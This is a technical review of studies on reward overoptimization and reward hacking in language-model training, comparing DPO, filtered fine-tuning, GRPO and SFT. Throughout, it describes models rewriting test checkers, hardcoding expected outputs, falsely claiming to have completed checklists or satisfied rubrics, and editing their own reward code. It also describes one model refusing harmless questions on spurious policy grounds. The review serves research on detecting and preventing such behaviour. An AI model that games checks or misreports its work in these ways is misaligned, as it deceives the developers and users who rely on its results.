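Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried each of the three losses with seven values of $\beta$, always on the same 92,000 comparisons. Each model first went through SFT on the task, and the resulting model served as the reference policy. The gold reward was the share of a trained model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, measured on 256 held-out posts.

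Under all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At the end of the epoch (one pass through the data), every run had used the same comparisons and made the same number of updates. KL divergence could therefore distinguish the runs that had overoptimized from those that had not, but the number of comparisons or updates could not.

The decline also appeared within single runs. With a weak penalty, most runs reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates at 128 comparisons per update, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated exposure cannot explain the decline. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain. The rise and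 fall also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue data.

When Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, and the best-of-n curve is also a quadratic in $d$. The fits therefore show that win rate varies smoothly with $d$, but not that direct preference methods resemble reinforcement learning more than best-of-n sampling.

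Win rate rose and fell in the same way when plotted against the square root of the reverse divergence, which is averaged over the reference policy's outputs. This divergence also explains why the average log-ratio on preferred summaries fell during training, even though training is supposed to favour them. The reference policy had already learned to imitate preferred summaries, so this average is roughly the negative of the reverse divergence and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference.

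### How a loss without a reward model can overoptimize

The loss depends on the relative probability of two responses, not on where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the reference policy assigns 10% probability to each of the preferred and rejected responses and 0.01% to a nonsense response.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 10% | 19.8% | 0.99% |
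| Rejected | 10% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Nonsense, absent from the data | 0.01% | 0.01% | 19.01% |
| Everything else | 79.99% | 79.99% | 79.99% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.13 nats | 1.41 nats |

Policies A and B both make the preferred response 99 times as likely as the rejected one, so $\rho$ is the same and all three losses have the same value for both policies. Policy A has learned the preference, but Policy B assigns almost no probability to either response and produces nonsense a fifth of the time.

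Rafailov and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, and any real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses. If the comparisons conflict in certain ways, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. In their simplest example, the data contain two responses, and each beats the other once. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two minimizes the loss, and so does a policy that gives nearly all its probability to a third response outside the data.

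The proof shows only that such policies exist. To test whether training produces them, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to imitate three paths through a tree with three branches at each step, then applied a direct preference loss to a single pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data at each of three penalty strengths. Repeated DPO runs produced noticeably different policies, as one would expect if many policies fit the loss equally well. Because the experiment used only one pair, the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in a language model trained on 92,000 comparisons.

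PPO makes an exploit more probable because the scorer rates it highly, whereas DPO can make a response more probable even though no judge has rated it or anything like it. Some of the fall in win rate under DPO may therefore come from drift into poor text rather than reward hacking in the strict sense.

Length is a clearer case of a flawed measure. Preference datasets tend to favour longer responses, and earlier work found that DPO exaggerates this bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its implicit reward better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and better with a small KL budget than with a large one. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first. Adding a length penalty changed how win rate varied with KL, but win rate still rose and then fell, so length cannot be the only problem.

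### Loss function and model size

KL divergence also left some differences unexplained. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none with IPO. Part of this advantage comes from distance, because IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$. The shape of the loss may be a reason, since IPO shrinks a gap once it exceeds $1/\beta$, while SLiC, which performed much like DPO, only stops widening it.

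The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger models under the same penalties and began to overoptimize almost at once. The larger models also reached higher win rates. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size barely affected where gold reward peaked. The results are compatible because they held the reward model fixed, whereas a larger policy under DPO is also a larger reward model. In their experiment, too, larger reward models made overoptimization milder.

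Proxy gain was a poor predictor of win rate. The closest thing these methods have to a proxy score is the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is how often it ranks a pair in the same order as the judge. Within a given model size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had a discernible relation to win rate, so someone watching only the training statistics would have missed the decline.

### When the comparisons no longer match the policy

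Because the comparisons usually stay fixed during training, the implicit KL penalty becomes less reliable as the policy moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show why by expanding the loss around the start of training, where $\rho = 0$:

$$g(\beta\rho) \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

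The middle term widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, and the squared term limits that gap. If the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term has on average the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant. If they come from the reference policy, this is true only while the current policy stays close to the reference. Once the two policies differ more, the squared term regularizes only responses that the reference policy would generate, and it can push probability towards responses outside the data.

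Nguyen and colleagues showed this in a problem with four possible actions by comparing the directions of two gradients, one of the squared term and one of the true KL divergence. The two agreed closely when the penalty was strong. As $\beta$ shrank and the policy moved further, the agreement fell quickly and could turn negative, meaning that the supposed penalty was pushing the policy further away.

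Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Weighting the pairs approximates training on fresh pairs from the current policy. A cap keeps a few very large weights from dominating. The pair in the earlier table would have a weight of about 0.04 under policy A and 0.0001 under policy B. Once a policy gives both responses very low probability, the pair barely influences it. This can stop the pair from pushing the policy further away, but it also leaves the pair almost unable to pull the policy back.

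Nguyen and colleagues report that the weighting mitigated overoptimization, especially with a weak penalty, and outperformed other methods meant to address it. They also cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both online and offline preference training overoptimized, but offline training degraded more as KL grew. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

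These results are evidence against using the method label to predict overoptimization, since offline preference training is the more supervised of the two methods but lost more performance. On-policy data seems to let training reinforce new exploits, but also to keep the penalty accurate for the responses the model now writes.

The penalty can also vary between comparisons. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust $\beta$ separately for each pair. Their method estimates how clearly the policy would separate the two responses under a slightly larger and a slightly smaller $\beta$, then moves $\beta$ in whichever direction improves the separation. They report a better trade-off between KL and performance than with TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. If so, how well a policy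 performs at a given distance depends on which comparisons the penalty restrains, even within one family of methods.

### Filtered fine-tuning with and without a KL term

Filtered fine-tuning applies a scorer to the model's own outputs, so it can be compared more directly with PPO. *SuperHF*, a Stanford student report by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, describes an early version in which a 1-billion-parameter model trained on its single highest-scoring answer to each prompt, for 2,000 rounds and without a KL term.

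Reward rose steadily, and the model learned to fill its answers with pleasantries. Asked how tourists pay for things abroad, it gave one vague sentence and then a long string of thanks, goodbyes and wishes for good health. Chatain and colleagues compared scores on one randomly chosen prompt, about what would make a friend's fridge stink. The final model's answer, which ended in the same string of goodbyes, scored 0.525 out of 1, while a human's answer and ChatGPT's both scored 0.361. On separate tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the filtered model did worse than the model it started from.

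| | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.638 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.559 | 0.705 | 0.534 |
| PPO | 0.576 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

This is overoptimization with a supervised loss. PPO did best on all three tests, but that is no evidence that it resists reward hacking. None of its nine runs raised the reward, and a method that fails to optimize the proxy has little chance to exploit it. Halfway through training, many of the runs began repeating fragments of words or producing nothing usable.

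Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, a fuller paper under the same title, used models of about 7 billion parameters and added a KL term. Their procedure sampled 16 answers to a prompt, took one training step on the best, and moved to the next prompt. The loss was

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first part of the loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers. The second is the reverse divergence, which penalizes the model for dropping responses that the reference policy would give. If an exploit goes from 1% of responses to 99.99%, the usual KL divergence is 4.6 nats, just below its maximum of $\ln 100$. The reverse divergence is 9.1 nats and grows without limit as the remaining responses disappear, which makes it well suited to preventing a collapse onto one answer.

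The two runs differed only in the coefficient on the KL term. With a coefficient of zero, the model earned the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to one another. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave this reply or a close variant to nearly every question that people had written to provoke harmful responses, and to some harmless questions. With a coefficient of 0.35, reward levelled off slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as before training.

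The reward that rose during the collapse came from a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the one used for filtering. It did not reveal the problem because the two models tended to give the same answer similar scores. A held-out scorer can serve as a gold reward only if it does not share the proxy's flaws.

Mukobi and colleagues varied the coefficient from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds at each setting. A wider range of values gave both high reward and varied answers when the model had first been instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned model is already some distance from the pretrained model, so a lower total distance from pretraining does not explain the better result.

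Repeated selection increased the optimization pressure on the proxy, consistent with the two-round arithmetic for best-of-16. In an 8,192-step run, reward kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of the step count. Sampling new answers after every prompt also produced higher reward than generating all the answers at the start and filtering them once.

### Filtered fine-tuning beside PPO

Mukobi and colleagues also trained models with PPO. They used GPT-4 to rate answers for unnecessary pleasantries meant to please a reward model, with higher ratings indicating less of this gaming.

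| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, pretrained only | 5.50 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 7.23 |
| Alpaca, then SFT on human-preferred answers | 5.95 |
| Alpaca, then PPO | 7.03 |
| Alpaca, then filtered fine-tuning with a KL term | 7.27 |

Filtered fine-tuning was rated 0.24 better than PPO on average, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. The measure is also suspect, because LLaMA got the worst rating even though no one had optimized it against a reward model. GPT-4 was probably marking down poor answers in general.

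In a tournament of eight models with GPT-4 as judge, the instruction-tuned model with filtered fine-tuning came first. The model with filtered fine-tuning from plain LLaMA did worse than its starting model, as did both PPO models, and Mukobi and colleagues suspect that all three had overoptimized. If they are right, filtered fine-tuning overoptimized when it started from plain LLaMA but not when it started from the instruction-tuned model. The evidence is thin because the 640 comparisons were spread over 28 pairings, or about 23 each, and in direct comparison GPT-4 preferred the instruction-tuned PPO model to the tournament winner 55% of the time.

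A larger problem is that PPO was much harder to get working. Over 100 runs with varied settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, and only 15% raised the reward at all, compared with 85% for filtered fine-tuning. Filtered fine-tuning reached its highest proxy reward without a KL penalty, whereas PPO's average proxy reward dropped from −1.85 at the best coefficient, 0.2, to −2.86 at zero. Mukobi and colleagues attribute this drop to unstable training. KL coefficients therefore can't be used to compare how hard two different methods have optimized, because a weak penalty can lead to strong optimization in one and failed training in the other.

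### Updates and samples across methods

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a better controlled comparison of accuracy. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on counting problems using either GRPO or filtered fine-tuning. In each problem, the model must apply several filters and transformations to a range of integers, then compute a single number, such as the sum or median of what remains. A program accepts an answer only if that number is right. Both methods used the same prompts and the same program. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of filtered fine-tuning to avoid a weak baseline, but used one fixed recipe for GRPO.

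The easy set had 100 prompts that the base model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 prompts ranging from easy to hard. The curated set contained the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base model solved in at least one, but not all, of eight attempts. Accuracy is the average over three runs, except for the base model and the random-reward control.

| Training | Samples drawn | Updates | Tokens trained on | Test accuracy |
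|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | | 67.3% |
| Filtered, easy prompts | 19,200 | 6,920 | 47.2 million | 65.9% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 19,200 | 300 | 12.4 million | 74.3% |
| Filtered, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 1,992 | 15.9 million | 69.6% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 300 | 23.0 million | 78.8% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts, random reward | 19,200 | 300 | 9.3 million | 47.7% |
| Filtered once, curated prompts | 14,016 | 1,664 | 13.4 million | 66.9% |
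| Filtered in three rounds, curated prompts | 14,016 | 1,963 | 16.7 million | 70.1% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 19,200 | 300 | 20.6 million | 77.8% |

On the mixed prompts, GRPO gained 11.5 points over the base model in 300 updates, and filtered fine-tuning gained 2.3 points in 1,992. On the easy prompts, filtered fine-tuning made 23 times as many updates as GRPO and finished slightly below the base model. Ranking the two methods by update count would put them in the wrong order on both sets of prompts.

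An update means something different in each method. GRPO drew 64 fresh responses for each update and used both passes and failures. Filtered fine-tuning went over the same accepted responses for several epochs, so its later updates fit the model more closely to a fixed dataset without further selection by the scorer. Most of those responses came from problems the model could already solve, and only 595 of the 7,961 in the mixed set were for hard prompts.

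The number of samples also fails as a common measure, since both methods drew 19,200 on the easy and mixed prompts. Even within GRPO, neither the sample count nor the update count shows what the updates optimized for. In one control run, a coin flip decided each reward, and accuracy fell by almost 20 points after as many samples and updates as in the successful run. Although this was a single run, it illustrates why a decline in performance after many updates is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since the random rewards did not consistently select for a proxy.

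Part of GRPO's lead came from sampling new responses as the model changed. On the curated prompts, GRPO beat single-round filtering by 10.9 points, and three rounds of filtering, each starting from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that gap. The three-round version drew no more samples in total than the single-round version. But the share due to resampling is uncertain, because the three-round version made more updates and trained on more accepted responses, and re-evaluating the same model on another machine could shift accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO's resampling 300 times instead of three, its use of failed responses, its comparison of responses within a group, its higher learning rate or its extra samples. Chaudhry did not separate these effects.

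Samineni and colleagues found a much smaller gap between GRPO and filtered fine-tuning on GSM8K, but their supervised method kept sampling from the current model during training. Chaudhry points to this difference and claims only that GRPO beat one recipe at one budget. Both sets of results are consistent with the number of selection rounds mattering more than the type of loss.

The study measured accuracy rather than hacking, so it doesn't show which method would exploit a flawed scorer more, but its results give reason for concern about GRPO at equal sample counts. On the hard test problems, GRPO trained on mixed prompts raised accuracy from 29% to 58%, while none of the single-round filtered models reached 30%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model already solved 98 of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved no more than that, so GRPO had made rare successes common. If a flawed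 scorer gives an exploit the same reward as an honest solution, GRPO could be expected to make rare exploits common too. If so, knowing which method was used would help predict which of two runs with equal sample counts would hack more, because GRPO gets more optimization out of each sample.

### Expert iteration with reflection

Hacking under expert iteration, which is repeated rounds of fine-tuning on filtered samples, also depends on how the model generates those samples. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that allow increasingly serious cheating. Anthropic researchers introduced the sequence earlier that year in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which studied whether mild gaming can lead to more serious gaming. In a middle task, the model can falsely report that it has completed a checklist, and in the last, it can edit the code that computes its own reward.

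One version of expert iteration trained on single attempts, while the other let the model reflect on an attempt and try again within the same conversation. In one example, the model first reported honestly that some checklist items were unfinished, then, after one round of reflection, claimed to have finished them all. Such a second attempt can earn a higher reward than the first and so pass the filter.

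The models trained on single attempts never tampered with their reward. With reflection, tampering appeared in two of three runs, although the models had not been trained on the final task. It was still rare, and three runs are too few to estimate a rate. Both versions used a supervised loss on outputs selected by a scorer, so neither the loss nor the label "expert iteration" explains the difference. With reflection, the models produced exploits that single attempts seldom or never produced, and the scorer could then select them for training.

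## Supervised training on demonstrations that contain exploits

The label "supervised" should offer the most protection in plain SFT, which has no scorer to exploit, but a model can still copy exploits from its demonstrations. Suppose a share $c$ of the demonstrations contain an exploit and the model produces that exploit at rate $q$. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-c\ln q - (1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

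which is smallest at $q = c$. A model that fits its demonstrations perfectly therefore hacks exactly as often as they do.

### Fine-tuning on deliberate exploits

In the extreme case, every demonstration is an exploit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that modified unit tests, skipped them or hardcoded the expected results. The paper treats the result as a reward-hacking version of GPT-4o and compares it with a baseline trained without hacks. It also describes a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat from a weak grader rather than by imitation, and another that did not cheat under a strong grader.

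*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, also used demonstrations of hacking. According to Khalifa and colleagues, most examples in its dataset were curated exploits. According to the paper's subtitle, hacking on harmless tasks generalized to misaligned behaviour.

Both papers show what SFT does when researchers choose the exploits. Developers are more likely to train on demonstrations that contain a few exploits nobody noticed.

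### Accidental exploits in Countdown-Code

In Countdown-Code, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using given numbers. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can earn the proxy reward without solving the puzzle, either by rewriting the checker to return True or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The true reward depends only on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

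Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Nobody told it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. They then kept every response with a proxy reward of 1, a common way to clean such data. Of the 15,599 responses that remained, about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were exploits. The filter could not remove them because it used the same checker that they had already passed. It also applied very little selection, about 0.03 nats, because it kept nearly all of the responses.

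Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning (GRPO), only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then used the o4-mini responses to fine-tune models that had not hacked, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT with 1.2% exploits, then reinforcement learning |
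|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak in training, 96.3% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to hack | below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not learn to hack | near zero |

Hacking was still close to zero after SFT, as expected from the loss function, and most of the increase came within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning had not made these models hack without the contaminated SFT, so the hacking can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, even though it became common only during that stage.

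In a control experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the demonstrations, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried with this model. The runs with and without exploits used the same losses and scorer and shared almost 99% of their demonstrations, so neither the training method nor the recipe can explain why only one of them hacked.

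In the contaminated runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, true reward fell as hacking became dominant. This result fits Li and colleagues' finding that training can amplify an exploit shared by all prompts, since rewriting the checker works on every puzzle.

The demonstrations also seem to have influenced which exploit the models used. When asked to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the checker, as o4-mini had done in some of its demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only with reinforcement learning, changed the target to 175, the value of 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Each model used its own kind of exploit in nearly all of its hacks. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

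The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, but in a different form. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated there, it typically hardcoded the results that the visible tests expected. Among its answers that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. A language model judged which answers were cheating, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

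### How much contamination it takes

Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and trained three smaller models on them. The table shows approximate hacking rates late in the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

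Hacking also began later with 5% contamination than with the larger shares. For Llama-3.2-3B, that delay was the only lasting difference, so one would need to know the contamination level to predict when hacking begins, but not to predict its final rate.

The share of exploits in the training data matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B reached 80% after seeing 100 exploits among 2,000 demonstrations, but stayed below 20% after seeing roughly 190 among 15,599. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models need a higher concentration of exploits to learn the behaviour. Another possible reason is that the larger dataset contained about eight times as many honest demonstrations, which may have taught the model to solve more puzzles honestly and so left it with less to gain from cheating.

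Results for Qwen2.5-3B offer some support for this explanation. The instruct version cheated in about 60% of its final responses with reinforcement learning alone, but hacking levelled off at about 19% when the model was first trained with SFT on demonstrations of which 5% contained exploits. SFT therefore appears to have reduced hacking in this model despite the exploits, presumably because the model learned to solve the puzzle from the other 95% of demonstrations. The two figures come from different evaluations, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

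Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the main result, since it resisted hacking even after contaminated SFT. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may explain this, but they did not test that explanation or try higher contamination on this model. The smaller Llama model hacked heavily at 5% contamination, so not all Llama models resist hacking.

### Answers written to satisfy a rubric

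Demonstrations can also contain an exploit that nobody would label as cheating. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended science questions. A language-model judge scored each answer by marking every criterion in a rubric as met or not met. Before reinforcement learning against this judge, the models were prepared in one of two ways, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric.

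In the SFT version, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student imitated them. The teacher was instructed to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers itself and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token. The student never saw the rubric in either version.

After 600 updates of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues searched the responses for claims that the response was correct or met the rubric. They had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, and told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text.

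| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states. The model that started from SFT generated claims that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. This answer received full marks. The model that started from distillation wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

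Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploit may have come from the teacher's answers. A teacher trying to satisfy a list of criteria may cover them and also state that it has done so. Its answers can still be good, but the student learns both habits, and reinforcement learning then rewards whichever one the judge accepts. If the judge accepts the statement alone, the model can leave out the content, which is harder to produce. On-policy distillation may transfer less of the habit of claiming coverage because the student never has to reproduce a complete teacher answer.

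The student also learned an exploit in a run where the teacher was asked for a complete answer based on the rubric, without being told to maximize the score. During reinforcement learning, the SFT-trained student learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By update 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The regraded score is the better evidence because the rule also flags legitimate step-by-step advice.

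In the first comparison, proxy reward would have wrongly predicted which model hacked more, because the model that started from distillation had the higher original score but hacked far less. The number of reinforcement learning updates could not have predicted the difference either, since it was the same for both models. The result also shows that on-policy data does not encourage hacking by itself, because in distillation the student trains on its own outputs but no scorer selects among them.

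The comparison has no hacking figures for a model trained directly with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say whether SFT added the exploit or distillation suppressed one that would have appeared anyway. The damage also varied with model size. On held-out science questions, scored by a different judge that required supporting evidence, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 after SFT and reinforcement learning and 0.829 after distillation and reinforcement learning, while the 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.682 and 0.735.

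### Documents about reward hacking

A model can become more likely to hack without imitating any solutions to the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pretraining documents. The synthetic documents described a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. One was a magazine essay, dated 2035, about how researchers had learned to value AI systems that find loopholes.

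Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether such documents could stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment. After this training, they ran GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. The system prompt described both exploits.

Nearly every run that started from the document-trained model was hacking after 10 to 15 updates. Without the documents, hacking started later and less reliably. Jose and Stastny attribute the difference to the documents presenting hacking favourably and teaching the model about exploits. But the comparison model was not trained on any additional documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this content from the effect of further training in general.

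The runs that learned to hack ended with a hacking rate of about 100%, with or without the documents. One would expect such a high rate when the tests are wrong, because correct programs fail them and only exploits earn reward. The documents therefore mainly changed whether and when hacking began, rather than the final rate.

The number of updates is a poor measure of optimization after that point, because when every response to a problem passes, GRPO's advantages are close to zero and the model almost stops changing. Jose and Stastny argue that each run therefore received about the same amount of training on hacks, whether it started early or late.

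The documents did not prevent broader misalignment either. On a combined score for behaviours such as deception and blackmail, where higher is worse, the hacking models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Two groups of models with the same final hacking rate can thus differ considerably in other ways, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

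### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Removing every exploit from the training data may not prevent reward hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an attempt to induce hacking by training on demonstrations whose final answers were all honest. The tasks were programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A response counted as a hack if it included a special case to satisfy a particular test.

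The recipe had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They checked the data by hand as well as with a language-model judge.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed.

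On new problems from the same distribution, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking decreased. The loss function and the 146 answers were the same in both cases, so whether hacking rose or fell depended only on the prompt before the answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the function should return the smallest of three numbers, and the model saw that a test expected 20 when the correct answer was 0. It considered a workaround, then wrote a correct function. Training on such an example without the system prompt teaches the model to think about satisfying wrong tests when nobody has asked it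 to.

The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hacking rates to begin with. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. One commenter suggested that a model that already thinks about hacking may learn little from the reasoning and more from the honest answers. Another proposed training on the answers alone to test whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers agreed but had not run this test.

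If the model perfectly fitted the 146 examples and others like them, it would never hack, because $c = 0$. The increase therefore reflects how a model generalizes from a small dataset it has not fully fitted. One commenter expected hacking to fall below its original level with much longer training.

Distance can partly explain the result. With the system prompt in place, the examples are the model's own honest responses to that prompt. If every problem has the same 28% hacking rate, matching these examples moves the model only $\ln(1/0.72)$, or about 0.33 nats. Without the prompt, the model must also learn to write as though the prompt were there, which normally moves it further. But distance doesn't show whether a change increases or reduces hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* swaps the prompts in the opposite direction, generating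 responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that permit it. This also changes what the model does under a given prompt, yet it reduced gaming of the training signal, including special-casing and overwriting evaluation functions.

### The distance that SFT hides

None of these experiments supports treating SFT as a safe stage of training. In Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning turned a rare exploit into the usual response, but whether it did so depended on a small part of the SFT data. Describing the training only as "SFT followed by GRPO" leaves out that detail.

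KL divergence does not capture that content either. Khalifa and colleagues did not report KL, but their figures allow a worked example. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrites the checker in 0.01% of its responses before SFT, and SFT on the contaminated data raises this to 1.2%, the share of demonstrations that do so. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 85% of responses sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. The bound that links starting rate to distance gives the minimum KL divergence for each stage, SFT and reinforcement learning.

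| From | To | Exploit rate | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before SFT | Contaminated SFT checkpoint | 0.01% to 1.2% | 0.05 nats |
| Contaminated SFT checkpoint | Final policy | 1.2% to 85% | 3.3 nats |
| Model before SFT | Final policy | 0.01% to 85% | 7.4 nats |

A training log that measures KL from the SFT checkpoint could show as little as 3.3 nats for a policy that is at least 7.4 nats from the model before SFT. The contaminated SFT itself contributed only 0.05 nats, but it cut the distance reinforcement learning had to cover by more than half. If SFT on clean data had left the exploit at 0.01%, a policy within 3.3 nats of that checkpoint could hack at most about 44% of the time. The same KL limit would therefore allow much more hacking in the contaminated run, and the log would not show the difference.

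Measuring distance from the model before SFT would correct the total after the fact, but would give little warning of hacking. SFT also teaches the model to write like o4-mini, and an average change of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. The exploits add only 0.05 nats, so the clean and contaminated checkpoints would be almost equally far from the pre-SFT model, even though reinforcement learning produced almost no hacking from the clean checkpoint and a hacking rate of 85% from the contaminated one.

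Sampling from the checkpoints before reinforcement learning begins would make them easier to tell apart. With the rates assumed here, a thousand responses from the contaminated checkpoint would contain about 12 exploits, while a thousand from the clean one would probably contain none. During reinforcement learning, if each update used 32 puzzles with eight responses each, the contaminated model would produce about three exploits per update from the start, and the clean model about one every 39 updates.

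## Reinforcement learning runs that vary the KL penalty, the length or the recipe

Reinforcement learning runs that start from the same checkpoint can also end very differently. They share a method label, so any difference in hacking must come from the settings, the scorer or chance.

### Two results on the KL penalty

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies against language-model judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges trained on those scores supplied the proxy reward. To test the KL penalty, the team used KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge. The policies hacked the reward in much the same way at every coefficient, and even those trained with coefficients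 above 0.01 earned high scores from the training judge.

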